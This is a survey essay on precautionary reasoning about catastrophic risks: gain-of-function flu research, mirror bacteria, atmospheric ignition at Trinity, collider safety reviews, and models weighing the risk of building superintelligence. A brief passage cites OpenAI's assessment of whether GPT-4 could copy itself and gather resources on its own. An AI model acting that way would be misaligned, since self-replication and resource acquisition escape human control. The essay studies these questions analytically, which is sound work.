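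Fouchier disclosed that NIH and the European Union funded his work and that he held a patent in the field. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who were campaigning for the pause, wanted someone with no personal stake to assess the risk. NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this kind of research across the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. A hundred laboratories as safe as Fouchier thought his was would have a combined chance of about 1 in 330 million each year, thousands of times lower than Gryphon's lowest figure. But Gryphon's highest figure is 50 times its lowest, and in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, called for more basic research on laboratory accidents.

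NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, under a new framework in which government reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of each project. The reviewers later cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, set to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The White House missed its deadline for the replacement.

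### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

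"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that nobody could make a mirror cell for at least a decade. It recommended that nobody try, even with containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped. Biologists gave up little by heeding the warning, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without a living mirror cell.

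Biologists discussed the warning two months later at Asilomar, on the 50th anniversary of the first conference there (Michigan Public, 2025). According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, one group of sessions considered whether to ban such research or find a responsible way to do it, and who should decide. Rice University has published the participants' 27 statements on how to govern biotechnology. Scientists met again in June 2025 at the Pasteur Institute in Paris to discuss mirror life.

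### Three forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak form, a strong form and a form that shifts the burden of proof:

- **The weak form** is the Rio Declaration's rule against using uncertainty as a reason for delay. Almost everybody accepts this, including people who maximise expected value, because they never wait for certainty anyway. The pause of 1974 needed no stronger principle.
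- **The strong form** requires people to stop or restrict an activity whenever it might do serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and stopping is expensive.
- **The burden-shifting form** forbids an activity until the people who want to do it have shown that it is safe enough. The warning about mirror life takes this form. How strict it is depends on what counts as "safe enough". If that means no risk at all, nobody could ever start anything. If it means a risk below a stated limit, the rule is much like a nuclear licence.

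The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is useless because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids the flu experiments because a virus might escape from a laboratory. But natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years over the last century, as Fouchier pointed out, and the research might help people prepare for the next one. Stopping it might therefore do serious harm, so the strong form forbids stopping too. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they concentrate on one danger, often the one that comes most easily to mind.

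Defenders of precaution mostly accept his objection to the strong form as he states it. They reply that a useful principle must specify when it applies and how much precaution it requires.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), based his version on a rule called maximin. Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule for life this is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that nobody who followed it could cross a street, because the worst outcome of crossing is death under a car. Gardiner, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

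- The decision-makers don't know the probabilities, or have good reason not to trust the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Mirror bacteria meet these conditions well, because nobody knows the odds, a plausible mechanism could lead to catastrophe, and the main benefits are available without making the bacteria. A short pause in recombinant DNA research also met them, but a permanent ban would have meant giving up genetically engineered insulin and much of modern biology. Whether the flu experiments meet them depends on how much the research helps. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right that safer research would do nearly as much good, the gains are small and Gardiner's rule supports stopping. If Fouchier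 is right, a natural pandemic might kill more people without the research, so stopping also has an unacceptable worst case.

One weakness of Gardiner's rule is that expected-value reasoning usually gives the same answer when its conditions hold. Suppose mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives but in the worst case would kill all 8 billion people. Making them would be worthwhile only if the chance of the worst case were below 1 in 800,000, and nobody could defend such a low figure for an organism that nobody has made. The rule still has a practical advantage because people can apply it without agreeing on a probability, so someone who wants to go ahead can't win the argument by proposing a very small one.

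Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportionate. Anyone who uses the principle must first specify how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence there must be for it, to justify a precaution. The precaution must then be consistent, meaning that the same harm threshold and standard of evidence don't also rule out the precaution itself. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

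If the harm is a pandemic and the evidence is a scientifically credible way of causing one, a ban on all flu research would fail the test of consistency, because stopping vaccine work could plausibly make a pandemic worse. The 2014 pause does better because it left more than 230 of the 250 projects alone. Asilomar did well on efficiency, since containment gave biologists much of the protection of a ban while requiring them to give up far less.

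### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions fairly clearly. Estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, and nobody has a tested method for choosing between them. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Whether it is a realistic one is more controversial, but many of the people who build the systems, including Hubinger, think it is.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. About 60 million people die each year, and some advocates of building superintelligence count many of those deaths as a consequence of delaying it. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure in five years can't be expected to care little about the gain. A defender of precaution can correctly answer that a pause only postpones the benefits for humanity, whereas extinction ends them for good, but this doesn't help the people who die during the pause. So AI doesn't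 meet Gardiner's conditions if everyone now alive has a say in what counts as a small gain. It comes closer if the gain is compared with everything that extinction would destroy, but that requires weighing one loss against another, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

Delay may also have an unacceptable worst case if only the careful developers stop. Biologists in 1974 didn't have this problem because every laboratory complied with the moratorium.

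Steel's version gives a clearer answer. If the harm is extinction and a credible mechanism is enough evidence, a pause that every developer observed would be consistent, because a few more years of ordinary disease wouldn't kill everybody. The test of efficiency would then favour pausing only the most capable general systems and leaving specialised medical AI alone. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe are roughly of this kind. But this answer depends largely on setting the threshold at extinction. If the threshold were 100 million deaths, a long enough delay might cross it too, and the principle would again forbid both pausing and continuing development.

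In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses precaution for a different purpose. He thinks general intelligence is itself a danger to any species that has it, so even an AI that does what people want would carry the risk. He derives a duty of caution from this, which includes responsibility for the welfare of any new intelligent beings. He doesn't conclude that AI research should stop, so the duty leaves open how much risk developers may take.

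The losses from a pause depend heavily on its length. The 1974 pause was short because biologists soon worked out how to make the experiments safer, for example by using bacteria that can't survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers haven't agreed on comparable safety measures for superintelligence, so nobody can say whether a pause would last seven months or several decades.

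## The first atomic bomb and particle colliders: small chances of destroying everything

In 1942, three decades before biologists paused their work on gene splicing, a few physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might kill everyone on Earth. One of them had suggested that it could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it couldn't and continued their work. In 1999 and 2008, physicists did similar calculations for two particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Hardly any of the physicists involved thought a disaster was likely. The physicists and their critics disagreed about how sure anyone has to be when a mistake would kill everybody.

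### Whether the air could burn

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only if they are hot enough to collide very hard. At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb would heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusing nitrogen then made the next layer of air as hot, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men wanted further experiments to rule out this possibility. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, did a rough calculation. He recalled in a 1991 interview with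 Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

The full argument compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast fragments, which heat the surrounding nuclei and electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so most of their energy escapes without heating the next layer. The physicists expressed the comparison as a safety factor:

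safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The fire can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported that it stayed above 1 at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed nearly the worst case, that two nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even with that assumption, the safety factor fell only to about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about 1 million degrees.

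Bethe also pointed out that stars contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees, and even there the reactions take millions of years, far too slow for an explosion. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless admitted at the end of their report a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated thirteen months after the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, which took place on 16 July 1945. But in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites this as a doubt that the project's leaders overrode when they carried out the test.

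Häggström's point about the missing measurements is stronger. Physicists didn't measure how readily nitrogen fuses until the 1950s, when a group at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used an accelerator built for the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke think nobody could call ignition impossible before then. The Oak Ridge group found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. That isn't very surprising, because their assumption was close to the worst case, and measurements usually widen a margin of safety calculated that way.

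Bethe told Horgan that at Trinity he was completely certain the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, and worried only that it might fail to go off properly. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less sure of the physics. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

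### Compton's three in a million

Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk he would accept, and Tegmark's "Compton constant" for AI is based on that figure. It comes from one magazine article, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959 after interviewing him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

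Compton's figure for the chance of ignition almost certainly didn't come from a calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability, nor any result from which someone could derive one. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that he asked Bethe about it in 2000, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had already written in 1976 that Buck misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also said that Compton never saw the calculations.

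Still, Compton may well have made the remark. Kent points out that he apparently never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as someone who would gamble with the human race. But a journalist's report 17 years after the event is poor evidence that anybody applied a limit in 1942, and no evidence about the real risk. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the article's figure.

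Compton's other remarks to Buck don't fit the limit of three in a million very well. He told her, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind, which sounds like an absolute constraint. Accepting a risk below that limit makes him a threshold deontologist at most. The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because with 8 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 24,000 expected deaths.

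### The race with Germany

The physicists' main reason for going on was that Germany might get the bomb first. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *James Hershberg's Interview*, Hershberg recounts how three Hungarian émigré physicists urged Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, warning that the Germans might already be working on one. With Hitler as the rival, even a small chance of a German bomb made a strong case for building an Allied one. (AI companies now make a similar argument about less careful competitors.)

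The chance of a German bomb was in fact much smaller than the Allies feared. Inside Science notes that Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. The Allied scientists didn't know this and kept racing Germany for two more years.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Liverpool in 1944, had accepted the argument only in a narrow form, in which an Allied bomb would deter a German one. He wrote in his 1985 essay that he had never imagined the Allies using theirs, "not even against the Germans" (passage reposted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

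In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked, since the Soviets were America's allies and thousands of their soldiers were dying every day. He stayed for another nine months because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave.

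The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that the accusation was false, but he still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

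Many of the others had also joined because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, Rotblat lists the reasons they gave for staying:

- The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
- Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came.
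- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

He adds that these were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and left others to decide how it would be used. Rotblat wrote this 40 years later and had an obvious interest in contrasting himself with the people who stayed, so his count may not be fair to them.

Staying wasn't necessarily irrational. Someone who reasons by expected value should drop a reason when the facts change, but may then find another, and ending the war with Japan quickly was a serious one. It needed a new calculation, because the alternatives were different and the bomb would now be used to kill a great many people, when ideally a deterrent against Hitler would have killed nobody. On Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues didn't redo the calculation. They already had a laboratory, colleagues and a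 fascinating problem, so they carried on without their original reason for coming, and tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

People who justify dangerous work by pointing to a rival could guard against this by writing down, before they start, what discovery about the rival would make them stop. Engineers do much the same when they set a temperature limit before the first launch. Rotblat had more or less done so, because his condition was so narrow. Even he wasn't confident that it would work again, and he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar war.

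### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek answered a letter in *Scientific American* about whether RHIC might create a black hole. He said it wouldn't, but mentioned another conceivable disaster, which he called "not plausible". Newspapers publicized this possibility. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

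Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might cause a disaster. It might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. If empty space isn't already in its most stable state, the collider might start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that this would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, the stable kind to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make a strangelet. They thought each of these conditions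 unlikely.

They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some far more energetic than anything in a collider, and they have been hitting one another and everything else for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's have happened close enough for us to have felt the consequences if one had destabilised space, and none has. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would destabilise space.

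The comparison with cosmic rays is less close for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, anything it makes flies on at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision. In RHIC the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) therefore looks at the rarer cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, which puts the chance of disaster at RHIC below about 1 in 50 million over ten years.

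That argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues replied that anyone willing to assume bad enough physics can get around any limit. They relied on theory instead, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's lifetime collisions about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion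 times on the Sun.

Physicists argued that the Earth would be safe even if the Large Hadron Collider made black holes. The black holes should evaporate at once, according to a theory of Stephen Hawking's that physicists widely accept but have never confirmed directly. If Hawking was wrong, electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Uncharged ones might pass straight through the Earth, but they would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser and have also survived.

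Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN. Any physicist can check their reasoning, whereas Fouchier could offer no such check on his quarantine factor, but they had the same kind of stake in the result as he did.

### What a tiny bound allows

Kent objected to how the physicists described their numbers. Multiplying them by a population of 6 billion, he got 120 expected deaths for the main bound of Dar and colleagues, and 60,000 for the most cautious bound of Jaffe and colleagues. With 8 billion people, the bounds for ten years of RHIC allow the following:

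| Bound | Chance of disaster is below | Expected deaths could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.16 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 160 |
| Dar and colleagues, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. He asked whether the bounds would be reassuring on their own, as some of the physicists had claimed. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 8 billion people, a risk that high would mean 800,000 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would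 be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were equal to their upper bound, about 2 in a billion a year, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassuring descriptions after Kent complained. Kent understood that by then the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version. The laboratory's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

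Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Multiplying them isn't absurd, though people dispute whether the result should decide anything when the probability is minute. A better objection is that Kent left out the benefits of the research. Kent answered that nobody would have let RHIC start if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists learned from it, and that most people are at least as averse to a small chance of losing everyone as to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths.

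British nuclear waste policy at the time set a limit of 1 in a million a year on the risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Kent scaled this to the world's population and arrived at a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for a global catastrophe, before counting future generations. That is roughly a thousand times stricter than the limit he would get by scaling up the Health and Safety Executive's rule for accidents that kill 50.

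Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an experiment may go ahead if its chance of ending humanity is lower than an asteroid's, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejected this because the existence of a natural danger doesn't justify adding another. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend it by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

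### When the safety argument is wrong

All these bounds assume that the argument behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

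Take the bound of 1 in 50 million from Dar and colleagues. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is about 0.3%. Suppose that even if the argument is wrong, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider destroys the Earth. Then

P(X) ≈ (0.00000002 × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 0.000003

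The result is about 150 times the bound and, by coincidence, equal to Compton's three in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reported number would barely change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

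An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Bomb designers made serious mistakes too. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

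In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because survivors would see an intact planet even if cosmic rays had destroyed most planets. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk lower than before, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

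Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act as trivial as dropping a pencil won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so they consider not dropping it just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper might be wrong. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion and their method raises that to one in a million, even someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

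The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the danger real, and Bethe could have said the same about the atmosphere igniting. If Dar and colleagues made a mistake, strange matter would still have to meet all the conditions that physicists think unlikely. If the 1 in 1,000 in the example were 1 in a billion, the risk would drop back to the original bound.

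Separate safety arguments help more than a lower probability estimate does, as long as one mistake can't defeat them all in the way that one fire could disable all the valves in Hansson's factory. The arguments about black holes at the LHC are connected in a way that helps. A black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that should make it evaporate. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, black holes would probably stay charged, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so the failure of the evaporation argument would strengthen the cosmic-ray argument.

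### Why AI developers can't argue the same way

Bethe knew which reaction would have to spread through the air and could calculate whether it would. He was applying a well-tested theory at energies below those physicists normally used in the laboratory, so he expected no surprises. AI developers have no theory from which to calculate what a system far more capable than people would do. They also have no natural evidence comparable to cosmic rays, which have caused collisions like those in colliders billions of times without destroying the Earth.

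In the formula, A would be a sound argument that such a system is safe. Nobody has produced one that experts generally accept, so P(A) is low and the risk depends mainly on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. The correction Ord and colleagues propose matters when the reported risk is tiny, but it would barely change an estimate of 10%. Hubinger's figure is more than 33,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

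*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reasonably argues that people who manage risks always have to work with rough, contested expert estimates, and that they have no alternative when they must make a choice. AI developers therefore still have to estimate the risk despite lacking a theory, but without one they can't justify the same confidence as the physicists.

Häggström notices that OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 ended its discussion of one danger much as the ignition report did. OpenAI thought GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said that further research was needed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which measurement they were missing, and physicists at Oak Ridge made it within a decade. OpenAI could test what GPT-4 could do, but no one has yet worked out what to measure to show that a superintelligence would be safe.

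## Calculations that favour building superintelligence despite the risk

Physicists defended their colliders by arguing that the risk to humanity was practically zero. People who put the extinction risk from AI at 10% can't say that, so they have to argue that the benefits justify the risk. Their best argument starts from the fact that everyone now alive will die anyway, most within a few decades. Superintelligence might postpone those deaths for centuries.

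### The break-even risk

Suppose that people now alive can expect another W years of life without superintelligence, and B years if someone builds it and it goes well. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With an extinction risk of x, building it gives people (1 − x) × B years on average, so the gamble lengthens their lives if

(1 − x) × B > W, which means x < 1 − W/B

If W is 40 years and B is 1,000 years, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%. Even with a 95% chance of killing everyone, building superintelligence would give people an expected 50 years of life instead of 40.

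Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sets B at 1,400 years, roughly the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That raises the break-even risk to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would still be 33%. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a heart patient who will soon die without surgery but might die during it, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

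The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which leaves out the option of building it later. Hardly anyone recommends never building it. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. The river authority made the same mistake when it compared its cheap dam only with no dam at all. A heart patient considering surgery should likewise ask whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

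Suppose the risk is 20% today but would fall to 5% after five more years of safety research. About 0.8% of people die each year, so about 4% of those now alive would die during the wait. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,000, or 800 expected years of life. Waiting gives 0.96 × 0.95 × 1,000, or 912, plus the five years of waiting. A 20% risk is therefore much too high to justify launching now, even though it is far below the break-even figure. At 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point.

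So the answer depends on what waiting would buy, as well as on how much the benefits are worth and whose lives count.

### What extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that would justify. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it would carry a 1% risk of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", but they show how the trade-off works.

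Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If another year of AI-driven growth raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of death, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is larger, so at first it's worth continuing. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Once they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the 10% gain and they should stop.

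How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When gamma is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

| Gamma | How much consumption grows before stopping | Years of using AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
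|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so people should stop immediately in all three cases.

Jones then considers a single gamble whose prize is infinite consumption. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, a result he finds unappealing. With a gamma of 2, the highest acceptable risk is only 7%, because even infinite consumption can't raise wellbeing above the ceiling.

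Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra wealth does, because extra years don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does. At a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk is about 5% if AI only raises growth to 10%. It rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. A 10% risk would therefore be too high for extra wealth alone, but acceptable if lifespans also doubled.

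Jones acknowledges that he left out the option of waiting for a safer version. Tom Houlden added that option in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, however, he reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The corrected results favour pausing in some cases.

### How long to wait

Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom's 2026 paper. In his basic model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterwards. Safety research lowers the extinction risk by a fixed proportion each year. If m₀ and m₁ are the two death rates and r is the rate at which the risk falls, his solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk is down to

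(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The table combines this formula with some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
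| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, because people gain little by waiting when safety research is going badly and don't need to wait long when it is going very well. But the calculation in the top row favours launching immediately at a 50% risk of extinction, simply because safety research is making little progress.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A 1 in 40 annual chance of death gives the right average lifespan, but for 8 billion people it means 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people are young enough to survive a short wait. If the formula uses the real death rate, rising as today's population ages, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about ten years. That is a bigger change than Bostrom gets in the same case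 by discounting future years at 3%, by making life after superintelligence twice as good, or by assuming that people value their later centuries less.

No single launch date is best for everyone. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone in their mid-eighties, with about a 10% chance of dying each year, would do best if the launch came as soon as the risk was down to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so she gains no safety from a launch until she gets older. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry, and adds that a society giving extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner.

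In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows again. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is then to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds safety tests, so that developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests are crude, and a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

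This plan depends on researchers keeping the finished system under control while they study it, and on someone being willing to stop at the last moment, when the rewards are close. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's head start is only a few months, which limits how long it could pause alone. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as by shifting the work to less careful developers or becoming permanent, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

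### Objections to Bostrom's sum

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the length and quality of the lives of people who already exist. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that this assumption practically guarantees the answer, because if humanity should gamble almost anything to make the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then humanity should gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call his assumption the correct moral view, but that it may be part of one and is worth working out separately.

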